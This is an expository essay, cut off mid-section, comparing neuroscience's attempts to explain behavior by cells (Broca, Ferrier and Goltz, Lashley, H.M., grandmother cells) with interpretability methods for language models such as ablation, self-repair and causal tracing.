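# How neuroscience tried to connect behavior with cells, and what interpretability can learn from it

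## Behavioral and cellular explanation: the problem and its terms

One of the oldest aims of neuroscience, the scientific study of the nervous system, is to explain what people and animals do by what happens in their nerve cells. Psychologists measure behavior, such as what a person can recognize, how quickly, and with which mistakes. Physiologists measure cells. Their two bodies of knowledge developed largely separately, and adding to either has proved far easier than connecting them.

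Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, now face a version of the same difficulty. Their field, interpretability, tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these researchers have one large advantage over brain researchers, because they can directly observe and change a network's internal states.

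### Faces and face cells

Face recognition is a good first case because so much is known about both the behavior and the cells. Most people can recognize more than 5,000 faces, according to *Effects of transcranial electrical stimulation on face identification and related perceptual processes*, a review of experiments that pass weak currents through the scalp. People recognize a face more easily upright than upside down, and more easily when they see its parts within a whole face. Many psychologists conclude that people take in a face as a single configuration. On a rival account, people process the eyes, nose and mouth separately, then combine the results.

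Monkeys have six small patches in each half of the brain where many cells respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Physiologists understand these cells well enough to reconstruct the face a monkey is looking at from the activity of a few hundred of them. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* reports both facts, but lists how the patches work together to produce the perception of an object as a major remaining puzzle. Researchers still disagree on the more basic question of whether the brain handles faces like any other object or has special machinery for them, perhaps with a gate that first determines whether an image is a face. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* treats this as a central debate in the field.

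Behavioral and cellular findings do not always match. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examines objects that look like faces. People see a face in these objects because of how the parts are arranged, but the face cells carried more information about the parts than about the arrangement.

Even if psychologists had fully described how people recognize faces, and physiologists could predict every signal of one face cell, nobody would yet know how such cells produce recognition. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) thought this unsurprising, because psychology describes subjects, physiology describes cells, and neither explains what it describes. Marr's test of an explanation was that anyone who really knew how cells detect a hand should be able to program a computer to do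 it. That test now looks too weak, because engineers routinely train networks that recognize hands and faces but cannot say how the networks do it.

### The parts of brains and networks

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons, and when these push its voltage past a threshold, it sends out a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so physiologists mostly count them and note when they occur. A neuron "fires" when it produces a spike.

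The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change the neuron's firing. Within that region, the neuron usually responds to some patterns and not to others. In the frog's eye, for example, the physiologist Horace Barlow found cells that fired most when a small black disc moved back and forth inside the receptive field. Showing the same disc to an intact frog made the frog turn, jump and snap.

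The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. A cortical area is a region of that sheet that differs from its neighbors in its cells, connections or responses. The monkey's face patches lie in inferotemporal cortex, a large region on the lower side of the brain that is important for recognizing objects.

An artificial network consists of units, which resemble neurons only loosely. (Many papers call them neurons all the same.) A unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

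*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation. A common choice of *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and *b* = 0, the activation is 2. If the second weight is −2 instead, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Engineers arrange units in layers, and each layer uses the results of earlier ones.

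A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Networks seldom have one unit for each feature, and a single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers look at a whole layer at once. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activations are the coordinates of a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A feature may correspond to a direction in that space, meaning a fixed mixture of units, and how far the point lies along that direction then measures how strongly the feature is present. Besides a correlation, Barez and colleagues ask that changing the activity along the direction also change the network's behavior in the matching way.

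Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" both for a property in the world and for the thing inside the network that stands for it. To avoid confusion, it helps to keep "feature" for the property and call the internal pattern a direction or a unit. An "active" feature is one whose internal pattern is present.

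A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an operation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of image networks in which weights link curve detectors to later units that respond to more complex shapes.

A language model is a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and produces new text one token at a time. Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are language models. Nearly all current ones alternate attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, with layers of ordinary units, which work on each position separately.

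### Marr's three levels

Marr proposed that understanding a machine that processes information, whether a brain or a computer, requires answering three kinds of question.

- The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why that solution is appropriate.
- The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps it takes.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps.

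Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which performs addition at the computational level. He explained why it adds by considering what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the total at zero. Marr observed that these conditions define addition, so a machine that multiplied prices would be solving the wrong problem, however well it worked.

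At the algorithmic level, the register needs a way to write numbers and a procedure for adding them. Most registers use decimal digits and carrying. To add 36 and 59, the machine adds 6 and 9 to get 15, keeps the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, for a total of 95. It could instead use binary digits and write 37 as 100101. The choice of representation affects which operations are easy, and addition would be much harder with Roman numerals.

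At the implementation level, an old cash register uses gears and a new one uses chips. A child who adds on paper from right to left uses neither, but may be following the same algorithm.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Several algorithms can compute the same sum, and many devices can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realizability. This is the main reason the problem of the face cells is hard. We can know what a system achieves without knowing how, and a list of its parts may not reveal what they do together. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four levels, with separate places for the mechanisms that run an algorithm and the hardware that realizes those mechanisms. By 1982, Marr had merged these two, leaving three levels, and was arguing that research should begin at the top.

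The same division works for claims about language models. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which argues that interpretability researchers should adopt Marr's scheme, gives an example from grammar. At the computational level, the claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. At the implementation level, the claim is that a certain set of units encodes singular and plural. Any of the three could be true while the others were false.

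### Behavioral and mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability researchers often divide their work into behavioral and mechanistic interpretability. Behavioral interpretability explains a model by systematically varying its inputs and studying its outputs, without examining its internals. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model by identifying the internal parts and operations that produce those outputs.

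*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes a behavioral experiment with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, so that with a shift of three A becomes D. Models of the GPT-4 generation could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. A general procedure for shifting letters should work about equally well in both directions, so this difference is evidence that the models were doing something else. Newer models may well manage both, but the reasoning does not depend on that. The experimenters needed only the models' input and output text to find the difference. Holtzman and Tan regard such work as a behavioral science in its own right.

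The mechanistic example is again 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, arrives at 95 without writing out any steps. They built a substitute model that replaced the original's units with more interpretable components, then followed the influence of one component on the next. They found two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

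They also tested part of this account by intervening in the model. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in some unexpected contexts, including a scientific citation where the model had to predict the publication year from the journal's volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model and the cash register are the same at the computational level but use different algorithms. Neither the model's correct answers nor its written explanation, which described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, would have revealed this difference. The tracing method is laborious, however, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

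Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioral approaches "at best, misleading". In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organized to produce a phenomenon, and in a language model that phenomenon is usually a behavior. A search for a mechanism therefore has to begin with a careful description of what the mechanism does. Behavior also helps researchers choose between candidate mechanisms, because different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs. For instance, an experimenter who tested Claude on sums that are hard for the approximate path might have found telltale errors before anyone examined the model's internals.

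They are right about mechanisms, and the addition study supports them. Its description of the two paths explains how the model adds, and its most convincing test was a change in an output, the year 1998. The remaining difference is in the evidence researchers use. Some observe or alter only the inputs and outputs, while others also observe or alter what lies between. Evidence from inputs and outputs alone is easy to gather and covers a wide range of behavior, but it can be consistent with several algorithms. Evidence about the steps in between can sometimes decide among them, but it takes much more work per question.

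The second also does more than confirm what people already suspect, although Holtzman and Tan complain that it has largely done only that. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes a counterexample. The researchers set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes in advance, and found that it did.

### The kinds of evidence, in order

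Students of the brain came to their methods one at a time, and each new method exposed a weakness in the ones before. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace part of this history and argue that research on image networks has followed a remarkably similar path, from single units that seemed to detect objects to doubts about how much those units explained. In rough order of date, the main kinds of evidence are these:

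- 19th century: damage. Physiologists removed parts of animals' brains, and physicians compared their patients' symptoms with the injuries they found after death. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who had lost the power of speech.
- 1920s to 1980s: single cells. Edgar Adrian recorded the signals of nerve fibers in the 1920s, and recordings from single neurons followed in the late 1930s. By 1972 several scientists had proposed that individual cells stand for whole objects. From the 1980s others put more weight on the joint activity of many cells.
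- 1970s and early 1980s: theory of the task. Marr and others asked what vision has to achieve before asking how cells achieve it.
- Around 1990: stimulation during a task. Physiologists began to stimulate small groups of neurons while monkeys made judgments about what they saw.
- 1990s and 2000s: imaging. Scanners showed activity across the whole living human brain, and researchers learned to read from it what kind of object a person was looking at.
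- 1986 to the 2020s: wiring diagrams. Anatomists mapped the nervous system of a tiny worm, and later teams mapped the brain of a fruit fly.
- 2017: a test on a known system. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience's methods to a microprocessor, a chip whose workings engineers already understood, and the methods failed to recover how it worked.
- 2025 and 2026: joint studies of language models, in which researchers use behavioral and internal evidence on the same system.

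## Evidence from damage: the dispute over where functions are located

For two centuries, some researchers have concluded that an ability resides in one part of the brain because damage to that part takes the ability away, and others have disputed this inference. The localizers held that each mental function has its own place in the brain, while their opponents held that the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, works as a whole. Both sides relied on evidence from damage, and each had results that the other could not easily explain.

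### From skulls to speech

Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician who settled in Paris in 1807, made localization famous. As Eling and Finger (2019) recount in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he rejected broad faculties such as memory and judgment and proposed 27 specific ones, among them music, wit and religious feeling. He placed 26 in the cerebral cortex and the other, the sexual drive, in the cerebellum, a smaller structure beneath the back of the cerebrum. Gall took most of his evidence from skulls, which he believed bulged over well-developed brain areas, and he dismissed observations that did not fit.

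In the early 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could still do. He cut away a pigeon's cerebellum in layers. According to *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, a notice from the time, the bird walked like a drunken person when he reached the middle layers and in the end could not hold any fixed position, although it still saw and heard well. Flourens concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. When he removed parts of the cerebrum in hens and pigeons, by contrast, the loss depended on how much tissue he took and hardly at all on where. Perception, judgment and will declined together, and birds often recovered from the smaller losses, so he concluded that the cerebrum was the same throughout.

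Gall's reply was much better than his evidence from skulls. He asked how anyone could know that the effects of a cut stopped at its edges. He denied that losing a function after a part was removed showed that this part alone was responsible for it. He also thought pigeons were a poor guide to people. All of these objections still apply to experiments of this kind.

The case of Louis Victor Leborgne revived localization. Leborgne lost his speech at 30, spent 21 years in the Bicêtre hospital in Paris, and died there in 1861 under the care of the surgeon Paul Broca. At the autopsy, Broca found damage toward the back of the lower left frontal lobe. He was looking for it because a colleague, Ernest Auburtin, had just described a man whose gunshot wound exposed the front of his brain. When Auburtin pressed lightly on the frontal lobe with a blade, the man's speech stopped in the middle of a word,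 and it returned when Auburtin stopped pressing.

Leborgne's brain was weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* reports that Pierre Marie, an early 20th-century neurologist, objected that the damage to the left hemisphere was extensive, and that Leborgne had suffered from epilepsy since his youth and had worsened for 11 years before he died. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015) compared a scan of the brain, which survives in a Paris museum, with a map of brain connections from 129 healthy adults. It found that the injury had also cut fibers running to distant areas. Leborgne may have lost his speech partly because healthy areas could no longer exchange signals.

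### The dog and the monkey

In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig passed electric currents into the cortex of dogs and found that stimulating different spots moved different parts of the body. The region that produces such movements is now called motor cortex. David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist, extended the finding to many other mammals. Meanwhile, Friedrich Goltz, a physiologist in Strasbourg, removed large parts of dogs' brains, first with a jet of water and later with cutting instruments, and saw no lasting paralysis.

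Ferrier and Goltz confronted each other at a medical congress in London in August 1881. *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory* (Tyler and Malessa, 2000) puts the audience at 3,000. Both men had brought animals, and *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals* (1882) describes the demonstration. Visitors could feel large gaps in the skull of Goltz's dog, but the animal seemed nearly normal apart from some clumsiness. Ferrier had destroyed the left motor area of one of his monkeys in January, and it had not been able to use its right arm since. Another of his monkeys took no notice when someone fired percussion caps close to its head.

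The experimenters then agreed to have the dog and the paralyzed monkey killed, and a committee received the brains. The monkey's injury was exactly where Ferrier had said it would be. The dog still had considerable parts of the cortex that Goltz believed he had removed, including some that Ferrier counted as motor centers.

Most physiologists took this as a victory for Ferrier. But Goltz went on to remove the entire cerebrum from dogs, kept one alive for 18 months, and reported signs of all the functions that the localizers had placed there. Charles Sherrington, who had studied Goltz's dogs, found that a dog could run, leap and turn even after nearly all the fibers from its motor cortex to its spinal cord had degenerated.

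Much of the disagreement came from differences between species, as Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) explain in *A robust role for motor cortex*. In humans and monkeys, some fibers from motor cortex run directly to the spinal cells that drive the muscles. In most other mammals, these fibers end mainly on intermediate cells. A stroke in human motor cortex usually leaves permanent weakness. After similar damage, monkeys regain most movements but not the fine control of single fingers, and rats lose very little. Ferrier had warned Goltz against generalizing from dogs, a warning that also applied to generalizing from monkeys.

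The choice of test matters too. Lopes and colleagues trained rats to cross an obstacle course, and those without motor cortex did as well as the others on repeated trials. The injured rats were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed, so an experimenter who had used only the stable course would have found no role for motor cortex.

### Lashley's rats and the patient H.M.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley took up Flourens's question with better measurements. For *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he destroyed cortex in rats, varying the size and location of the injury, and ran them through mazes with different numbers of blind alleys. Some rats learned a maze after the operation. Others learned it beforehand, so Lashley could measure what they retained. He later examined each brain and compared the injury with the rat's errors. Errors rose with the amount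 of cortex destroyed, especially in difficult mazes, and the location of the injury made little difference.

Lashley concluded from this that the loss depends on how much tissue is missing, which he called mass action, and that any intact part of an area can perform the whole area's function, which he called equipotentiality. He accepted that these principles had limits, since rats needed their visual cortex to tell patterns apart, although a small remnant of it was enough. But in *In Search of the Engram* (1950), after three decades of looking for the physical trace of a memory, he joked that the evidence sometimes made learning seem impossible.

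A maze was a poor choice of task for settling the matter. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, and if it loses one of these it can use the rest. A larger injury takes away more of them. Errors would therefore rise with the size of the injury even if every one of these senses had a precise location. Lashley was right that no single spot held the maze habit, but he could not infer from this that the cortex was uniform. (Later researchers searched for memory traces by stimulating cells, with more success.)

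Three years after Lashley's essay, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., to treat his severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but H.M. could hold new information for only about 30 seconds. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described his lasting amnesia in 1957. Milner later found that he improved from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, even though he forgot he had ever practiced. He also kept many memories from before the operation.

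This was hard to reconcile with a cortex in which only the amount of tissue counts, because one kind of memory depended on a particular region and another did not. The region was evidently needed to form memories of events, but it could not be the only place they were stored. Localization had survived in a more modest form than Gall's or even Ferrier's. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues found that H.M.'s operation, like Leborgne's stroke, had also damaged connections to distant areas.

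### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

Goltz understood the logic of these experiments better than his opponents did. Gamboa (2020), in *Goltz against cerebral localization*, reconstructs his reasoning. A single dog that can still see after an operation proves that the missing area is not the only one that can support sight. If the dog can no longer see, the cause may be a side effect of the surgery, which may pass. Goltz had made this mistake himself. In 1876 he reported that injured dogs had permanently lost the ability to hold things with their front paws, but he withdrew the claim three years later, after watching such dogs for longer.

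Gamboa seems right that the localizers had direct evidence only of localized symptoms and inferred localized functions from them. But Goltz overreached in the other direction. An ability that survives an operation may still have depended on the removed area beforehand, if something else has since taken over.

Modern neuroscientists frame the issue as one of necessity and sufficiency. A part of the brain is necessary for a behavior if the behavior cannot occur without it, and experimenters test this by destroying or silencing the part. It is sufficient if activating it can produce the behavior. Ferrier's paralyzed monkey was evidence of necessity, and Fritsch and Hitzig's twitching dogs were evidence of sufficiency.

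Psychologists added a way to separate functions. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another, as H.M.'s operation impaired his memory for events but spared his mirror drawing. However, the impaired task may simply be harder. In a double dissociation, other patients show the reverse pattern, so difficulty alone cannot explain both results. Barbara Knowlton and colleagues reported one in 1996. Patients with amnesia gradually learned to predict the weather from combinations of cards but remembered little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but failed to learn the predictions.

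Even a double dissociation does not prove that the brain has a separate part for each task. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut took an artificial neural network that read words and damaged it in two places. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, and damage in the other mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, although no part of the network was devoted to either.

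### Why small circuits mislead

All of this reasoning assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. *Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail badly even in circuits of only a few cells.

In the simplest case, cell X drives cell Y. Silencing X stops Y and activating X starts it, so X looks both necessary and sufficient. If another cell can drive Y when X fails, X is no longer necessary, although nothing about X has changed. If X drives Y together with three other cells, activating X still starts Y, and the experimenter may call X sufficient without noticing the other three.

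Inhibition can hide a cell's influence completely. Suppose cell A inhibits cells B and C, and C also inhibits B. B receives an input of 10 and C an input of 5, and each inhibiting cell subtracts its activity from its target's input. When A fires at 2, C fires at 5 − 2 = 3, and B fires at 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. When the experimenter silences A, C rises to 5, and B fires at 10 − 5 = 5. B's activity has not changed, so A appears to have no influence on B, although it inhibits B directly.

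Feedback also makes the effects of a manipulation hard to predict. In one of Parker's simulations, an inhibitory cell held back an output cell, and the output cell excited the cell that drove them both. Strengthening the inhibition made the output cell's activity rise and fall in a cycle instead of quieting it as expected, because each drop in output also weakened the drive to the inhibitory cell. Effects can also spread to cells that have no connection with the manipulated cell and no part in the behavior. Neurologists call such distant effects diaschisis.

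These are toy circuits, but Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) found an example in living animals. They trained rats to press a lever in a precisely timed pattern. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats could still perform it after the researchers permanently destroyed their motor cortex. The team found much the same in zebra finches. As Hu and colleagues describe it, silencing a song area disrupted singing at once, while destroying the area caused only a temporary deficit.

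These areas would have seemed necessary if researchers had only silenced them, and unnecessary if they had only damaged them permanently. The usual explanation is that suddenly silencing an area disrupts circuits downstream, which later recover their normal activity. Goltz had made the same argument about the temporary effects of surgery. This explanation also implies that a faster, cleaner intervention is not necessarily more informative.

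One remedy is to disturb two parts together. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice had to wait before moving. Activity in a frontal area of each hemisphere during the wait predicts what the mouse will do. When experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could restore the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have established.

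### Ablation and self-repair in artificial networks

Artificial networks ought to be ideal subjects for this method. A researcher can silence exactly one component, run the same input again, and then put the component back. There is no bleeding, and since the weights stay fixed, the network has no time to relearn. The usual procedure is to replace a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on some unrelated text. Sometimes the results are as neat as a localizer could wish. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing selected attention heads takes away particular capabilities. (An attention head is one of the several components that work side by side in an attention layer.)

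Researchers still found compensation. The standard example is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in producing the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

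Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. They removed individual heads from several families of models and compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with how much that score fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Such repair followed the removal of many heads in later layers. It was seldom complete and varied greatly from word to word, and in some cases the model did better without the head.

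Self-repair happens partly because models repeatedly rescale their activations according to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including other signals that favor the right word. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to this. Some of the rest came from units that normally erase part of the head's output and have nothing to erase once the head is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task.

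Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, whether simple statements were true or false. In each model one or two units carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting this core signal, they turned it down gradually. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 is no difference between true and false, and λ = −1 is the opposite signal. They then measured how much each later component supported the right answer, and found that this followed a straight line:

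*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is the support that the component gives when the core signal is absent, and the slope γ is its response to that signal. Suppose a component has *own* = 1 and γ = −3. Normally its support is 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the right answer. When the core signal is removed, its support rises to 1. The component still follows the same rule, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

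Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between, whereas a backup that responds only to a failure should do nothing up to some point and then respond. This is good evidence for their task but less convincing as an account of all self-repair, because they chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity. *Copy Suppression* also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small work differently from the two suppressing heads.

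Anyone trying to describe a circuit faces the same practical problem on either account, because a component can look unimportant in the intact model and matter a great deal once something else is missing. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any measurement of that component in the intact model. Their remedy resembles the experiment on both hemispheres of the mouse. They measure the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

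In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that did about as much damage, the ranking no longer found the backups, so which heads compensate depends on which heads are missing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. Lashley's principle of mass action would have predicted the opposite.

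### Locating a fact and editing it

Besides ablation, researchers can use causal tracing to localize something in a network. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to find where restoring normal activity brings back a lost answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Next, they keep the noise but copy the original activity back into a few neighboring layers at one word. They interpret a larger recovery in the probability as a sign that the restored activity carries more information about the fact.

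On average, recovery was greatest in the early to middle layers, at the last word of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore changed the weights there, and the model began to output a new, false fact that they had chosen. They seemed to have found where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest result, as it should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They checked 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, one by one, and found that it did not. In the layer that Meng and colleagues normally edited, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

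The main editing method that Hase and colleagues used succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer they tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But when they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. If so, tracing shows where information passes through the model, while editing shows where a change is enough to alter the answer. Similarly, Fritsch and Hitzig could move a dog's leg by stimulating its cortex, although Goltz's dogs could still walk after he removed the cortex.

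Later work has mostly supported this result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites experiments that confirm it in other models. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for removing knowledge, avoids the early layers where tracing scores peak in two Llama models, because editing them significantly harmed the models' general abilities. However, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing layers chosen by tracing did slightly better on most measures than editing the last three. Some editing methods, such as *Moir* (2026), still use tracing to choose their layers.

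Tracing can still help find the broad region to edit, as Park and Jo (2026) show in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same region as in ordinary language models, the early to middle layers at the last word of the subject, and editing worked well there. But the best layers for editing didn't exactly match those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying the edits.

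## Evidence from single cells: the grandmother-cell dispute

An injury destroys so many cells at once that it reveals little about what any one of them does. Recording from a single neuron shows exactly when it fires, but physiologists still have to work out what the firing represents and whether the animal's behavior depends on it. The boldest proposal was that one cell might represent a whole person or object. Neuroscientists have argued about this idea for more than half a century, mostly under the name "grandmother cell", which started as a joke.

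### Gnostic units, mother cells and face cells

In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued in earnest that the sequence of visual areas must end in cells for particular faces, hands and places, which he called gnostic units. As Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, he drew on three kinds of evidence. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that, from one visual area to the next, cells respond to more specific patterns and over a wider range of positions. Monkeys without inferotemporal cortex had trouble telling objects apart by sight. And some people with brain injuries develop agnosia, in which they can see but no longer recognize things of a certain kind, such as faces. Konorski proposed that units for similar things lie together, so damage to one patch of cortex would cause one kind of agnosia. He guessed where these patches were, and many of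 his guesses were good.

Jerome Lettvin, who taught at MIT, knew nothing of this when he told his students a tall tale in about 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

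Gross was at MIT, recording from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. By 1972 he and his colleagues had reported some cells that fired selectively to hands and others to faces. These findings confirmed only part of Konorski's theory, though he thought they confirmed it, because even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to many different faces. Physiologists also found little sign of similar cells for fruit or tree branches, which matter to monkeys too. Gross suggests this is because a monkey has to distinguish many individual faces, all built alike, but rarely needs to tell one banana from another.

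Horace Barlow, who had found the cells in the frog's eye that respond to a small moving disc, developed a general doctrine from such findings in 1972. He argued that describing what single cells respond to and how they influence one another is enough to understand perception. He also proposed that fewer cells are active at any moment at higher stages, that each stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that faster firing indicates greater certainty that this thing is present.

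Barlow nevertheless rejected grandmother cells. He thought that one cell could not capture everything a person perceives in looking at a grandmother, and that a small group of cells would have to do it together. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the brain in 1890, so Barlow called his own cells cardinal cells, since cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. (Marr objected that even a confirmed grandmother cell would leave open how and why the brain had built it.)

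### One cell, many copies or a sparse code

Much of the later dispute arose because people used "grandmother cell" for several different claims. Taken literally, a grandmother cell is the only cell that represents the grandmother, so a person who lost it would lose their concept of her. Hardly anyone has believed this. Gross uses the term more loosely, for any number of cells that all respond to the grandmother and to nothing else, like the 18,000 in Lettvin's story. In a sparse code, by contrast, each thing activates only a small share of the cells, but each cell helps represent several things.

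The difference affects how many things a set of cells can represent. A region with 1,000 cells can represent 1,000 things if each thing has its own cell, but only 100 if each has ten identical cells. In a sparse code, each thing might also activate ten cells, but the groups can overlap, so there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups. Groups that overlap heavily are easy to confuse, so the usable number is much smaller, but still far more than 1,000.

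Many textbooks treat this as a decisive argument against grandmother cells, but Collins and Jin argue in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that it applies only to cells that represent what a person is currently seeing. Those cells must be able to represent any possible scene, while a memory system needs room only for what the person has stored.

They illustrate this with an older model. Each person activates 50 of 1,000 input cells, and a memory cell has connections from the 50 cells that were active when it stored its person. When that person reappears, the memory cell receives 50 signals. An unrelated person activates only two or three of those cells on average, while a glimpse of a quarter of the stored person's features activates 12 or 13. If the memory cell fires at ten signals or more, it will respond to a glimpse of the right person and very rarely to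 anyone else. The model therefore needs both the memory cells, which act as grandmother cells, and the population code in the input cells.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best evidence came from people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, which surgeons had removed from H.M. According to *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell*, a news report from the time, eight patients each saw between 71 and 114 pictures of people, places and other things.

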